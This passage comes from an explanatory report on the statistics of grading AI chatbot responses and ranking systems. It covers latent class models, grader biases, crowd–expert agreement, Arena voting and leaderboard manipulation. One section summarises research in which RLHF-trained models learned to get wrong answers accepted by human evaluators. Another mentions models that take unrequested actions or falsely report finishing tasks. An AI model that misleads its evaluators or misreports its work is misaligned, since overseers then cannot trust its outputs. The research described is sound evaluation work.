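In the toxicity data, GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1% against the experts' labels. If its true sensitivity and specificity were at least this high, between 50% and 71% of the responses were toxic. This range includes both the experts' figure of 65% and the three-grader formulas' estimate of 51%. Allowing for uncertainty in GPT-4's error rates widens the range to between 47% and 74%.

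Both limits of the range came from GPT-4, so adding GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 didn't narrow it. A larger panel is therefore no substitute for one grader with well-measured error rates. The bounds assume only that the graders perform no worse than the stated minimums on the new responses. If GPT-4's error rates stayed the same, its labels alone would put the prevalence at 65%.

The precision of the estimate also depends on whether the team records who gave each grade. When Chen and colleagues used only the number of AI models that flagged each response, and the models' average error rates, they got a range of 35% to 73%, nearly twice as wide as when they used which models flagged each response. A larger set of 28,194 responses had only these totals, and its range was 55% to 100%. A volunteer project can avoid this loss of precision by storing every grade with an anonymous identifier for the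 grader.

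## Whether the inferred class is quality

Suppose half of a chatbot's responses are long and half are short, and half of each group are correct. Several volunteers grade the responses without checking any facts. Each volunteer passes 90% of the long responses and 10% of the short ones, independently of the other volunteers.

These grades contain no information about correctness, because each volunteer passes exactly half of the correct responses and half of the incorrect ones. They still look excellent by the usual measures. Any two volunteers agree on 82% of responses, and their kappa is 0.64, the same as for two graders who are each right 90% of the time. The Dawid–Skene model fits perfectly because the grades are conditionally independent given the length of the response. It estimates that half of the responses are good and that every volunteer is right 90% of the time. If five volunteers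 all pass a response, the model's estimated odds that the response is good are 59,049 to 1.

Adding one careful volunteer would not help. Someone who ignored length and graded 90% of responses correctly would agree with each of the other volunteers half the time, as expected by chance. The model would still fit perfectly and would give this volunteer's grades no weight because they would look random. Adding a second careful volunteer would make the problem detectable, because the two would agree with each other on 82% of responses, while the model predicts 50%.

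### Latent class and true class

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, distinguishes between the latent class, which a model constructs from the grades, and the true class, which depends on what the researchers want to know. Each grader has separate error rates for the two classes. For example, a volunteer might pass 10% of bad responses if "bad" means short, but 50% if it means incorrect.

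The true class also needs a definition. Spencer gives the example of a defendant who committed a crime but against whom the evidence is too weak to convict. The correct verdict is "guilty" as a matter of fact but "not guilty" as a matter of law. Similarly, if a chatbot gives the right tax deadline but cites a page that doesn't mention it, whether the response counts as correct depends on the definition.

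Spencer builds on a result that Uebersax published in 1988. A latent class model cannot make a grader look less accurate than they really are if two conditions hold:

1. The model's estimates of the grader's false-positive rate (the share of bad responses passed) and false-negative rate (the share of good responses failed) add up to no more than 100%. This means that the grader does at least as well as chance at telling the latent classes apart.
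2. Once we know the latent class of a response, its true class tells us nothing more about the grades.

The result follows because the model splits the truly bad responses between its two classes. The grader passes those in the bad class at the model's false-positive rate and those in the good class at the model's sensitivity. The true false-positive rate is therefore a weighted average of these two rates. By the first condition, the sensitivity is at least as high as the model's false-positive rate, so the average can't be lower than that rate. In the length example, half of the incorrect responses are long, so the average is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50%. The same reasoning applies to false negatives.

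The averaging also shows how much the model exaggerates. Let a be the share of truly good responses that the model puts in its good class, and b the share of truly bad ones that it puts there. With d again standing for sensitivity plus specificity minus 1,

true d = (a − b) × estimated d

Every grader's d shrinks by the same factor, so if a is larger than b, the model can rank the graders correctly while overstating how good they all are. In the length example, a and b are both 0.5, so the true d is zero.

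The second condition fails if volunteers who like long responses also notice some of the errors in them. Long, correct responses then get more passes than long, incorrect ones, and the guarantee no longer holds. Spencer constructs an extreme case in which the model greatly overestimates one of the error rates.

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers error rates, not the number of errors. Suppose 95% of the responses in the length example were correct. The volunteers would wrongly pass half of the remaining 5%, or 2.5% of all responses. The model would put half of all responses in its bad class and estimate that the volunteers wrongly pass a tenth of those, or 5% of all responses. So it would understate the false-positive rate and overstate the number of false positives.

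Spencer uses "invalidity" for the gap between error rates for the two classes, and separates it from sampling error and from errors from sources such as a misspecified model. Collecting more grades reduces only the sampling error.

### Hearing tests and college grades

Spencer compares latent class estimates with known answers in two datasets. One, from *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, covers 666 people who took three hearing tests and were also assessed by a reference method. The other is a 2005 survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates. They answered three questions about low grades: whether they had ever received a D or F, whether they had ever received an unsatisfactory or failing grade, and what their worst grade was. University records showed who had received a D or F.

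| | False positives, model | False positives, reference | False negatives, model | False negatives, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Hearing test 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| Hearing test 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |
| Any D or F | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| Any failing grade | 1.2% | 1.8% | 45.1% | 59.0% |
| Worst grade | 3.2% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 25.0% |

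The model understated 11 of the 12 error rates, most of them by a lot. The exception was the false positive rate on the question about the worst grade, where the difference is small enough to be noise. The three AI graders of toxic responses in the previous section fit the same pattern, since the three-grader formulas estimated all their sensitivities and specificities to be at least as high as the figures from the experts' labels.

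The survey is especially relevant to volunteer grades because people made the errors. For the three questions, the true d is 74%, 73% and 75% of the model's estimate, a nearly constant factor, as the formula predicts. The simplest explanation is that about a quarter of the graduates with a D or F answered all three questions as if they had never had one, perhaps because they had forgotten or were embarrassed. The model grouped them with the graduates who really had none, so it estimated that 45% of the graduates had received a D or F, when the true share was about 60%.

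### Confident wording and neat formatting

Graders of AI responses could share a similar blind spot if they rely on features that are easier to see than correctness. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident wording is one of these features. They gave AI models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, and others to use simple or complex language. Paid workers on Prolific marked errors in the responses, and separate groups rated the responses' overall quality and assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 responses for each type of error themselves and used the results as reference grades.

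The workers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive responses than in cautious ones. They also got one comparison backwards, marking more factual errors in the cautious responses than in responses written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with ratings of quality. Better answers may sound more confident, so this correlation doesn't show that confident wording caused the higher ratings. The evidence on missed errors is stronger because the researchers deliberately varied the wording, but it depends on reference grades from people who knew what the study was about.

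A separate experiment in the same paper examined what goes into an overall score. One group of workers marked ten types of errors, and another rated the same responses from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors, which take more work to notice than refusals, had a much smaller effect. Workers rated a response to the wrong prompt below the one shown next to it more than 97% of the time, so most were paying attention. This check can detect carelessness, but not a shared preference for style.

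Later studies suggest that people's preference for style is weaker when the content stays the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to make responses longer, more list-like, more full of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the majority's choices had a correlation of −0.12 with the exaggerated features, so people slightly disliked them. The correlation was +0.36 for a reward model, an AI model trained to predict human preferences. AI judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

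Lists were a partial exception. Reward models strongly preferred them but conflicted with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, which suggests that people often preferred the lists too. In data used to train the reward models, annotators picked the structured answer in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer was structured. That figure alone isn't enough to establish a bias, because the structured answers may also have been better. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the first author and one volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses with and without formatting, and chose the formatted version in 57% of their 60 verdicts. With so few verdicts, that result is hard to distinguish from no preference.

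These results are compatible with those of Hosking and colleagues, because someone who doesn't particularly like confident prose may still be less likely to notice a wrong figure in it. None of the studies found people grading almost entirely by style, as the volunteers in the length example do. But even a weaker shared bias would inflate the estimates of accuracy.

### Wrong answers that convince more people

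A weakness that graders share becomes more serious if developers train AI models to get good grades. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward a model for responses that people like, or that a reward model predicts they will like. This training can favour responses that exploit what graders tend to overlook.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two small models, now well out of date. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 freelancers hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They could read the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten university students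 had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgments. The reference answers for the reading task came from several people who had no time limit, and those for the programming task came from a full set of tests for each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong responses accepted, before RLHF | Wrong responses accepted, after RLHF |
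|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the models' training, although the models were hardly more often correct. The evaluators put in no less effort than before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

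Aggregating grades can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted. If five people grade a wrong answer independently and each has a 70.2% chance of accepting it, the majority accepts it 84% of the time. If each has a 46.7% chance, the majority accepts it 44% of the time.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training. In the reading task, the code had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems in the version based on Chatbot Arena preferences and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the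 original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that training for human approval can reward misleading people. Their work gives good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF produces an effect as large as the original study reported. It has less bearing on whether graders can be fooled together, because the original study's evaluators had the passage in front of them and still accepted most of the persuasive wrong answers, regardless of how those answers were produced.

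### Crowds that are kinder than experts

Crowds and experts can also disagree when the responses contain no persuasive errors, because they have different ideas of what a good response is. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared how three communication experts and paid crowd workers rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The ratings covered 21 components of empathy, such as validating emotions or giving unsolicited advice. People wrote the supportive replies, so this is indirect evidence about AI responses.

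The crowd's average ratings were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 components. Median agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.33 between the crowd and the experts, 0.58 between pairs of experts, and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model from 2025. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts classed as dismissing the other person's feelings. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the others took it as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, or showing understanding.

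Some of the gap is leniency, which the many-facet Rasch model would not correct. The model measures each grader's severity relative to the other graders, so it can detect a volunteer who is more lenient than the rest of the crowd, but not a crowd that is more lenient than the experts. Averaging the ratings of several workers on the same conversation didn't remove the gap either, since their mean still agreed with the experts less well than the experts agreed with one another.

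The gap was smaller in other tasks. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) ran a small pilot with non-experts for *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organization RAND. Three administrative assistants graded 47 school essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded 48 answers from an AI model to specialized biology questions. Each group used the same rubric as the experts who supplied the reference grades.

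The non-experts' grades differed from the experts' by an average of 15.9% of the scale for essays and 18.7% for biology. On the six-point essay scale, that is a little under one point. GPT-4.1, an AI model from 2025, had average errors of 13.4% for essays and 12.0% for biology. In a comparison that allowed for differences between individual graders, its advantage was statistically significant for essays but not for biology. Dev and colleagues stress that the pilot was very small. People with little background in biology may have come this close to doctoral-level biologists because the rubric broke each answer into up to 22 specific points, which leaves less room for a general impression.

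*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also found that crowd workers agreed less with other human coders than AI models did, on both more and less reliable tasks. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to discourage workers from using AI. The workers did disagree more about texts that had divided the other coders, so their disagreement partly reflected real ambiguity in the texts.

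### Where crowds judge much as experts do

Crowds have done better at judging whether public statements are true. For the doctoral thesis *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) collected thousands of these judgments from non-expert workers and compared them with professional fact-checkers' verdicts. The two often agreed. The quality of the workers' judgments depended on when they made them and how experienced they were, and it improved in studies that followed workers across several sessions. Soprano also studied the cognitive biases that affect these judgments, so crowds still make some shared errors on this task.

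Unlike most chatbot responses, such statements make a specific claim that a worker can compare with evidence from elsewhere. The volunteers who labelled wetland photographs also had a clear question and could see the relevant evidence in the image, and their majority label usually matched the experts' label. Evidence is less useful when evaluators lack time to read it, as was the case for those who had three minutes to judge long passages. A chatbot's answer may also contain twenty claims, and a volunteer may check one or two and judge the rest by how they sound.

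It also matters whether the crowd and the experts are answering the same question. "Does this photograph show shoreline erosion?" means much the same to both. But in the empathy study, the experts judged whether a reply showed understanding by checking its wording against a formal framework, while the crowd may have given people credit for good intentions. Kumar and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

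Their own data show that a crowd doesn't always agree closely with experts on a familiar or visible feature. The crowd agreed well with the experts' median rating on whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, with a kappa of 0.70. Asking questions to learn more about someone's experience is also easy to see, yet the crowd's kappa for it was only 0.51, while the three pairs of experts reached 0.74 to 0.84. On four of the 21 components, the crowd agreed with the experts' median rating at least as well as two experts typically agreed with each other, but all four belonged to the two frameworks on which the experts agreed least. A crowd can therefore appear to match experts partly because the experts disagree with each other.

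Disagreement among experts can also make a crowd look worse than it is. Suppose a crowd's verdicts are right 80% of the time, an expert's are right 90%, and their errors are independent. They agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of pass/fail grades, so a team that treats the expert as the truth will underestimate the crowd's accuracy by six percentage points. If the crowd and the expert both favor long answers, the team can instead overestimate the crowd's accuracy, because shared mistakes count as correct grades. Expert grades are most useful as a reference when several experts grade separately, with enough time and a definition of quality they can apply consistently.

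### When the crowd's preference is the target

For some purposes, there is no reason to prefer the experts' grades. If a company wants to know which answers its customers enjoy reading, and customers enjoy long answers, then the volunteers in the length example are right 90% of the time and the latent class is the true class. Chatbot Arena's votes are direct evidence of what its visitors prefer, even when those visitors have not checked any facts.

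In one part of the empathy study, the experts may have been the wrong standard. For nine components, the people who had asked for support had also rated how the replies made them feel. The crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were on six of the nine, with a median kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. If the aim is to make people feel understood, their own ratings are hard to overrule. But Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the people who asked for support may both have given high ratings out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar even if they didn't agree about which replies were better.

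Preference depends on whom the team asks and when. A user who reads a confident answer with the wrong deadline may be pleased with it in December but not in February, after receiving a penalty for missing the actual deadline.

A team that cares about both satisfaction and correctness can ask graders about each separately, but graders may not judge them independently. When Hosking and colleagues showed workers a response that belonged to a different prompt, the workers marked more factual errors in it, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Its irrelevance seems to have made its facts look wrong too.

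## From graded responses to system scores and rankings

Whether wrong grades distort a system score depends on what kind of errors the graders make.

### Which errors cancel

Random grading mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of responses, so they have little effect on a comparison between systems. A volunteer who occasionally clicks the wrong button will sometimes raise a system's score and sometimes lower it.

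Grading errors that occur at the same rate for every system bias the scores but don't change the ranking. Suppose graders pass 90% of good responses and 40% of bad ones. A system with 60% good responses gets a pass rate of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%, and a system with 70% good responses gets 75%. Both scores are too high and the gap between them is half its real size, but the better system still ranks first.

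The order is no longer safe when the error rates differ between systems. Take two systems that each give 60% good responses. Graders pass 90% of the good responses from both, but they pass 40% of the first system's bad responses and 60% of the second's. The scores are

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%

The graders have created the whole gap of eight points. Collecting more grades only makes the gap look more certain.

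Differences of this size are plausible. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by even more after the model was trained on Chatbot Arena preferences. Assigning graders to responses at random keeps lenient graders from mostly grading one system, but it can't help when every grader finds one system's mistakes harder to spot.

### One confusion matrix for all systems

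The Dawid–Skene model gives each grader a single confusion matrix for all systems, so it can't represent a grader who is fooled more often by one system than by another.

If three graders with independent errors grade equal numbers of responses from the two systems above, a two-class model fits the pooled grades perfectly, so checking the fit reveals no problem. The model estimates that each grader passes 89% of good responses and 45% of bad ones. Averaging the estimated probabilities for each system gives scores of 62% and 70%, still eight points apart.

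Correcting for the graders' average error rates would make the comparison worse. Across both systems, the graders pass 90% of good responses and 50% of bad ones. Correcting the pass rates with these figures gives (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 50% for the first system and (78 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 70% for the second. This widens a false gap from 8 points to 20.

A team can fit the model to each system separately, which recovers the true 60% for both if errors are independent within each system. This requires a lot of data, because graders barely distinguish the second system's good responses from its bad ones. With three graders, reducing the standard error of that system's score to five points would take roughly 10,000 responses.

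### Partial credit and stable rankings

Bonagiri and colleagues designed STABLEVAL to produce rankings that don't depend much on which graders happened to take part. It fits a Dawid–Skene model with priors, again with one matrix per grader for all systems. Each response then earns its posterior expected credit:

credit = Σ_c P(class c | grades) × v(c)

where v(c) is the value of class c. If incorrect, partly correct and correct responses are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and a response has probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% of belonging to these classes, its credit is 0.55. The system score is the average credit of the system's responses.

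They define the stability of a ranking method as the average Kendall's tau between the ranking from all graders and the rankings from random subsets of those graders. For rankings without ties, tau is the share of pairs of systems in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Six systems form 15 pairs, so swapping two adjacent systems gives a tau of (14 − 1) / 15 = 0.87.

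The theory gives expected credit less of an advantage than it first seems to. Bonagiri and colleagues formally claim that a majority vote is never perfectly stable if a single vote decides even one response. This holds only if two systems are nearly tied, a condition that appears only in their proof sketch. They also prove that STABLEVAL's rankings stabilize with more responses, but so do rankings based on majority votes on pass/fail grades if every subset of graders does better than chance and makes errors at the same rates on all systems, because the pass rate then rises with the share of good responses.

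In their simulations, the ordinary Dawid–Skene model, which gives each response its most probable class, produced the most accurate scores. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points.

| Simulation | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 grades per response | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 9 grades per response | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 40% of graders adversarial | 9.2 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

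With three grades per response, expected credit did worse than a majority vote, although the paper's text describes it as consistently better. This is probably because the model assumes the same prevalence of good responses for every system, which pulls their scores closer together. Suppose one system gives 90% good responses and another 10%, and a single grader is right 80% of the time. The grader passes 74% of the first system's responses and 26% of the second's. Expected credit counts each pass as 0.8 and each fail as 0.2, which moves the scores to 64% and 36%, even further from the true values.

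The rankings hardly differed. In the simulations that varied the number of grades per response, stability was 0.985 to 0.988 for majority votes and 0.989 to 0.992 for the other two methods.

Bonagiri and colleagues also used four datasets of human grades. For these, they reported the standard deviation of each system's rank across subsets of graders, averaged over the systems. A lower value means the ranks are more stable.

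| Dataset | Graders | Systems | Unanimous responses | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, general questions | 65, mostly experts | 6 | 16.6% | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| ConvAbuse, abuse in conversations | 8 annotators | 2 | 78.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS, factual accuracy of summaries | 169 crowd workers | 2 | 65.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR, medical summaries | 2 experts | 6 | 69.2% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

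Expected credit was the most stable method on MT-Bench, but it ranked the six systems in the same order as majority vote. The methods tied on the two datasets with two systems each, where only one pair can swap places. On the medical summaries, expected credit was the least stable, but no method could produce a reliable ranking from 78 grades in total and four to eight responses per system.

The low unanimity on MT-Bench also overstates how much the graders disagreed. They compared two responses at a time, and the researchers converted a win to "correct", a tie to "partly correct" and a loss to "incorrect". A middling response would beat a weak opponent and lose to a strong one, so it could get conflicting grades from graders who agreed on how the responses ranked.

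A ranking can be highly stable and still be wrong. Listing the systems alphabetically, for example, gives a perfectly stable ranking regardless of their quality. In the example with scores of 70% and 78%, any subset of the graders would put the second system first, given enough responses, so a false ranking would get a perfect stability score.

### More responses or more graders

A team that can collect 1,000 grades will estimate an average score more precisely by grading 1,000 responses once each than by grading 100 responses ten times each. If half of all responses are good and graders are independently right 80% of the time, the standard error of the pass rate is 1.6 percentage points with one grade per response, 2.5 points with five and 3.3 points with ten. Grading the same response again reduces only the grading error, while grading a new response also reduces the error from having sampled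 a limited number of responses.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) confirms this for rankings. In studies simulated from real human ratings, grading each document once consistently gave more stable rankings than grading half as many documents twice. But a team that also wants to estimate the graders' error rates needs some documents graded by more than one person.

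Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology had a different goal and made a different recommendation. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) say the usual three to five graders per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. The underlying study, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), simulated two AI models that label items, for example as toxic or harmless. One drew its labels from the same distribution as humans did, and the other mixed in noise. The researchers varied the total number of grades from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500, and checked when a statistical test could tell the models apart.

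The best design depended on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy measures how often a model's most common label for an item matches the most common human label. Total variation compares the full distributions of labels, so a model scores worse if it calls a comment toxic 80% of the time when only 60% of people do. The table shows the smallest budgets that were enough to detect a fairly large difference between the models (30% noise).

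| Human grades behind the simulation | Accuracy: total grades | Accuracy: grades per item | Total variation: total grades | Total variation: grades per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness of texts | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

At 80 grades per conversation, a budget of 500 grades covers only six conversations. Six can be enough in the simulation because the noisy model has the same proportion of noise in every conversation. A real chatbot may handle most prompts well and fail badly on a few, and a sample of six would probably miss those few. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on newly collected data. Their results are a good argument for using many graders per response when a team wants to know how opinion divides on each response, but a team that wants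 to estimate the share of good responses should still favour grading more responses.

The best split between items and graders per item can also depend on how the simulated models' scores are compared. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that a test based on the average size of the models' errors needed at least 25 graders per item, even with 1,000 items. A test that counted how often one model came closer to the human grades worked better with more items and fewer graders per item.

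### Intervals that cover both responses and graders

A score is uncertain because other responses would have given a different result, and also because other graders would have. If graders share the work evenly, the variance of a pass rate is roughly

V_r / N + V_g / G + V_e / (N × K)

for N responses, G graders and K grades per response. V_r is the variance between responses, V_g the variance in leniency between graders, and V_e the random error in a single grade.

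Suppose ten volunteers each grade 100 different responses, about half of the grades are passes, and the volunteers' leniency has a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Sampling of responses and random grading errors contribute a standard error of 1.6 points, and the choice of volunteers contributes 10/√10 = 3.2 points. The 95% interval should therefore be about ±7 points. An interval that treats the ten volunteers as fixed, as STABLEVAL's does, would be only ±3 points. If the same ten people graded 10,000 responses, the ±7 interval would narrow only to ±6, because the error from the choice of volunteers would remain.

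*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in real data. The earlier simulations had treated the grades for each item as if they came from new people, but in a dataset of toxic comments, the same people had graded batches of 20 comments. Keeping those batches together raised the number of grades needed to detect a difference between models from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures and roughly doubled it on the others.

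To compare two systems, it's best to calculate an interval for the difference between their scores. If the same volunteers grade both systems equally often, a volunteer's overall leniency cancels, and only their leaning towards one system matters. A bootstrap can estimate the remaining uncertainty:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement, keeping both systems' responses to a prompt together.
2. Draw graders at random with replacement.
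3. Keep the grades that the drawn graders gave to the drawn responses, repeating any that were drawn more than once.
4. Calculate the difference between the two average scores.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

This procedure works for simple averages, although it counts some of the random error more than once, so the interval may be somewhat too wide. It is risky with the Dawid–Skene model because drawing a grader twice has the same effect as one volunteer copying another. Refitting the model with each grader left out in turn avoids this problem. The procedure also requires an identifier for each grader, which public datasets often omit.

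Such intervals do not account for errors that all graders share. If every volunteer passes 40% of the first system's bad responses and 60% of the second's, the interval will narrow around an eight-point difference as the data grow.

### Turning votes into a ranking

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, has no grades to average, so it uses the Bradley–Terry model to convert visitors' choices into scores. It assumes that system A beats system B with probability

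1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

and finds the scores θ that make the observed votes most likely. Arena has counted a tie as half a win for each side. It then converts the scores to the scale used for chess ratings, on which a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of decisive votes and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4%.

A simple win rate would favor systems that faced weak opponents. On the MT-Bench votes, for example, STABLEVAL, which ignored who the opponent was, ranked GPT-3.5 second and Claude-v1 third, while a Bradley–Terry analysis of the same dataset put Claude-v1 second.

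*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) lists three assumptions behind the model: the votes are an unbiased sample, chains of comparisons connect all the systems, and preferences are transitive, so a system that beats B should also beat any system B beats. A single score can't show that a system wins on code and loses on poetry, so the system's rank depends on what visitors happen to ask.

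### What bad votes can do

Random votes shrink the gaps between systems but don't favour any system in the long run. If visitors cast a tenth of their votes by coin flip, a true lead of 100 points shrinks to about 90. In a limited dataset, random votes can still change the order of systems with similar scores.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on about 55,000 public Arena votes covering 64 models. They replaced 10% of the votes with random ones and followed three models. One rose from 39th to 34th, one fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. Chance would produce movement in both directions, and the three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes. So the result shows how imprecise ranks in the middle of the table are, but doesn't suggest that random votes give any model a lasting advantage.

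Adversarial votes favour a particular model, and when they made up a tenth of the votes, each of the three models chosen rose by at least four places. An attacker has to recognize which model wrote an anonymous response, but this isn't difficult. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues identified the model with more than 95% accuracy.

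Filtering out voters who disagree with others is unlikely to solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues gave four motivated computer science students unlimited time and clear criteria to grade answers to open-ended questions. Fleiss' kappa did not exceed 0.28 on any criterion, so a filter based on agreement could easily remove sincere voters.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes that most influenced the top of the ranking. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. In both votes, it had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

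This is a worst case, since removing two random votes would almost never change the leader. The result mostly means that two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, which an interval around each score would also show. However, Huang and colleagues found that Arena's ranks based on such intervals could also be fragile. One model lost its sole first place when they removed a few votes.

On MT-Bench, it took 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) to change the leader. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert graders and carefully chosen questions made the ranking more robust. Both may have helped, but MT-Bench also compared only six models, and a ranking is harder to change when the top models' scores are further apart.

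### Private tests and published scores

A ranking can also mislead even when every vote is honest, if developers choose which scores to publish. Singh and colleagues reported that some developers tested many versions of a model privately on Arena and published only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena.

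The best of several noisy scores is usually too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. The 95% intervals were about ±20 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. A developer who could publish only the higher score would gain from luck alone. With intervals of that width, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

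In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the paper's simulated gain of about 100 points came from an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that new votes make it disappear. The smaller figure is more credible as an estimate of the effect of luck alone, since it is close to what the sampling error of 3,000 votes implies. But if the site keeps the test votes, new votes only dilute the lucky ones, and about half of the advantage remains after another 3,000 votes. The site could remove the advantage immediately by leaving the test votes out of the published score.

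Choosing between versions that really differ is harder to judge. LMArena sees a benefit in letting developers find the version people like best. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will optimize for Arena's voters instead of general quality. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains elsewhere. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters.

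For Llama 4, for example, Meta entered a version customized for human preference in Arena's ranking and released a different version to the public. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena added the public version to the ranking, changed its policies and said that Meta should have made the customization clearer.

### Arena's current controls

Arena's rules now address several of these problems. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena marks an unreleased model's score as preliminary until the public release. The developer must commit publicly to releasing the model within two weeks of the score's publication, and must give Arena access for at least 30 days. If the developer withdraws access sooner, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again. After the dispute over private testing, Arena also promised to mark retired models and, if a developer had tested more than ten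 versions at once, to label the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

The ranking also counts only votes cast while the models were anonymous, which excludes votes from the mode where visitors pick the models themselves. The site has used bot protection, limits on the number of votes and checks for unusual voting patterns, and Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that it was adding logins and further bot tests. These measures make manipulation harder, but they don't correct the ranking when honest visitors all miss the same mistake.

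Arena also has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October and that it sells detailed evaluations, based on its users' feedback, to AI developers and other businesses. Arena has also added an alignment ranking, which covers whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute facts to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. A visitor comparing two responses side by side may not notice these failures without checking the work.

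## What a small set of expert grades adds

If every volunteer makes the same mistake, researchers can't detect it from the volunteers' grades alone. Expert grades for some of the same responses can expose the mistake, so researchers often collect them for a small part of a dataset and use them to correct the rest.

Suppose volunteers grade 2,200 chatbot answers, and their majority vote passes 70% of them. Experts then grade 200 of these answers, chosen at random:

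| | Volunteers pass | Volunteers fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Experts fail | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Measured against the experts, the volunteers' majority vote has a sensitivity of 108/120 = 90% and a specificity of 48/80 = 60%.

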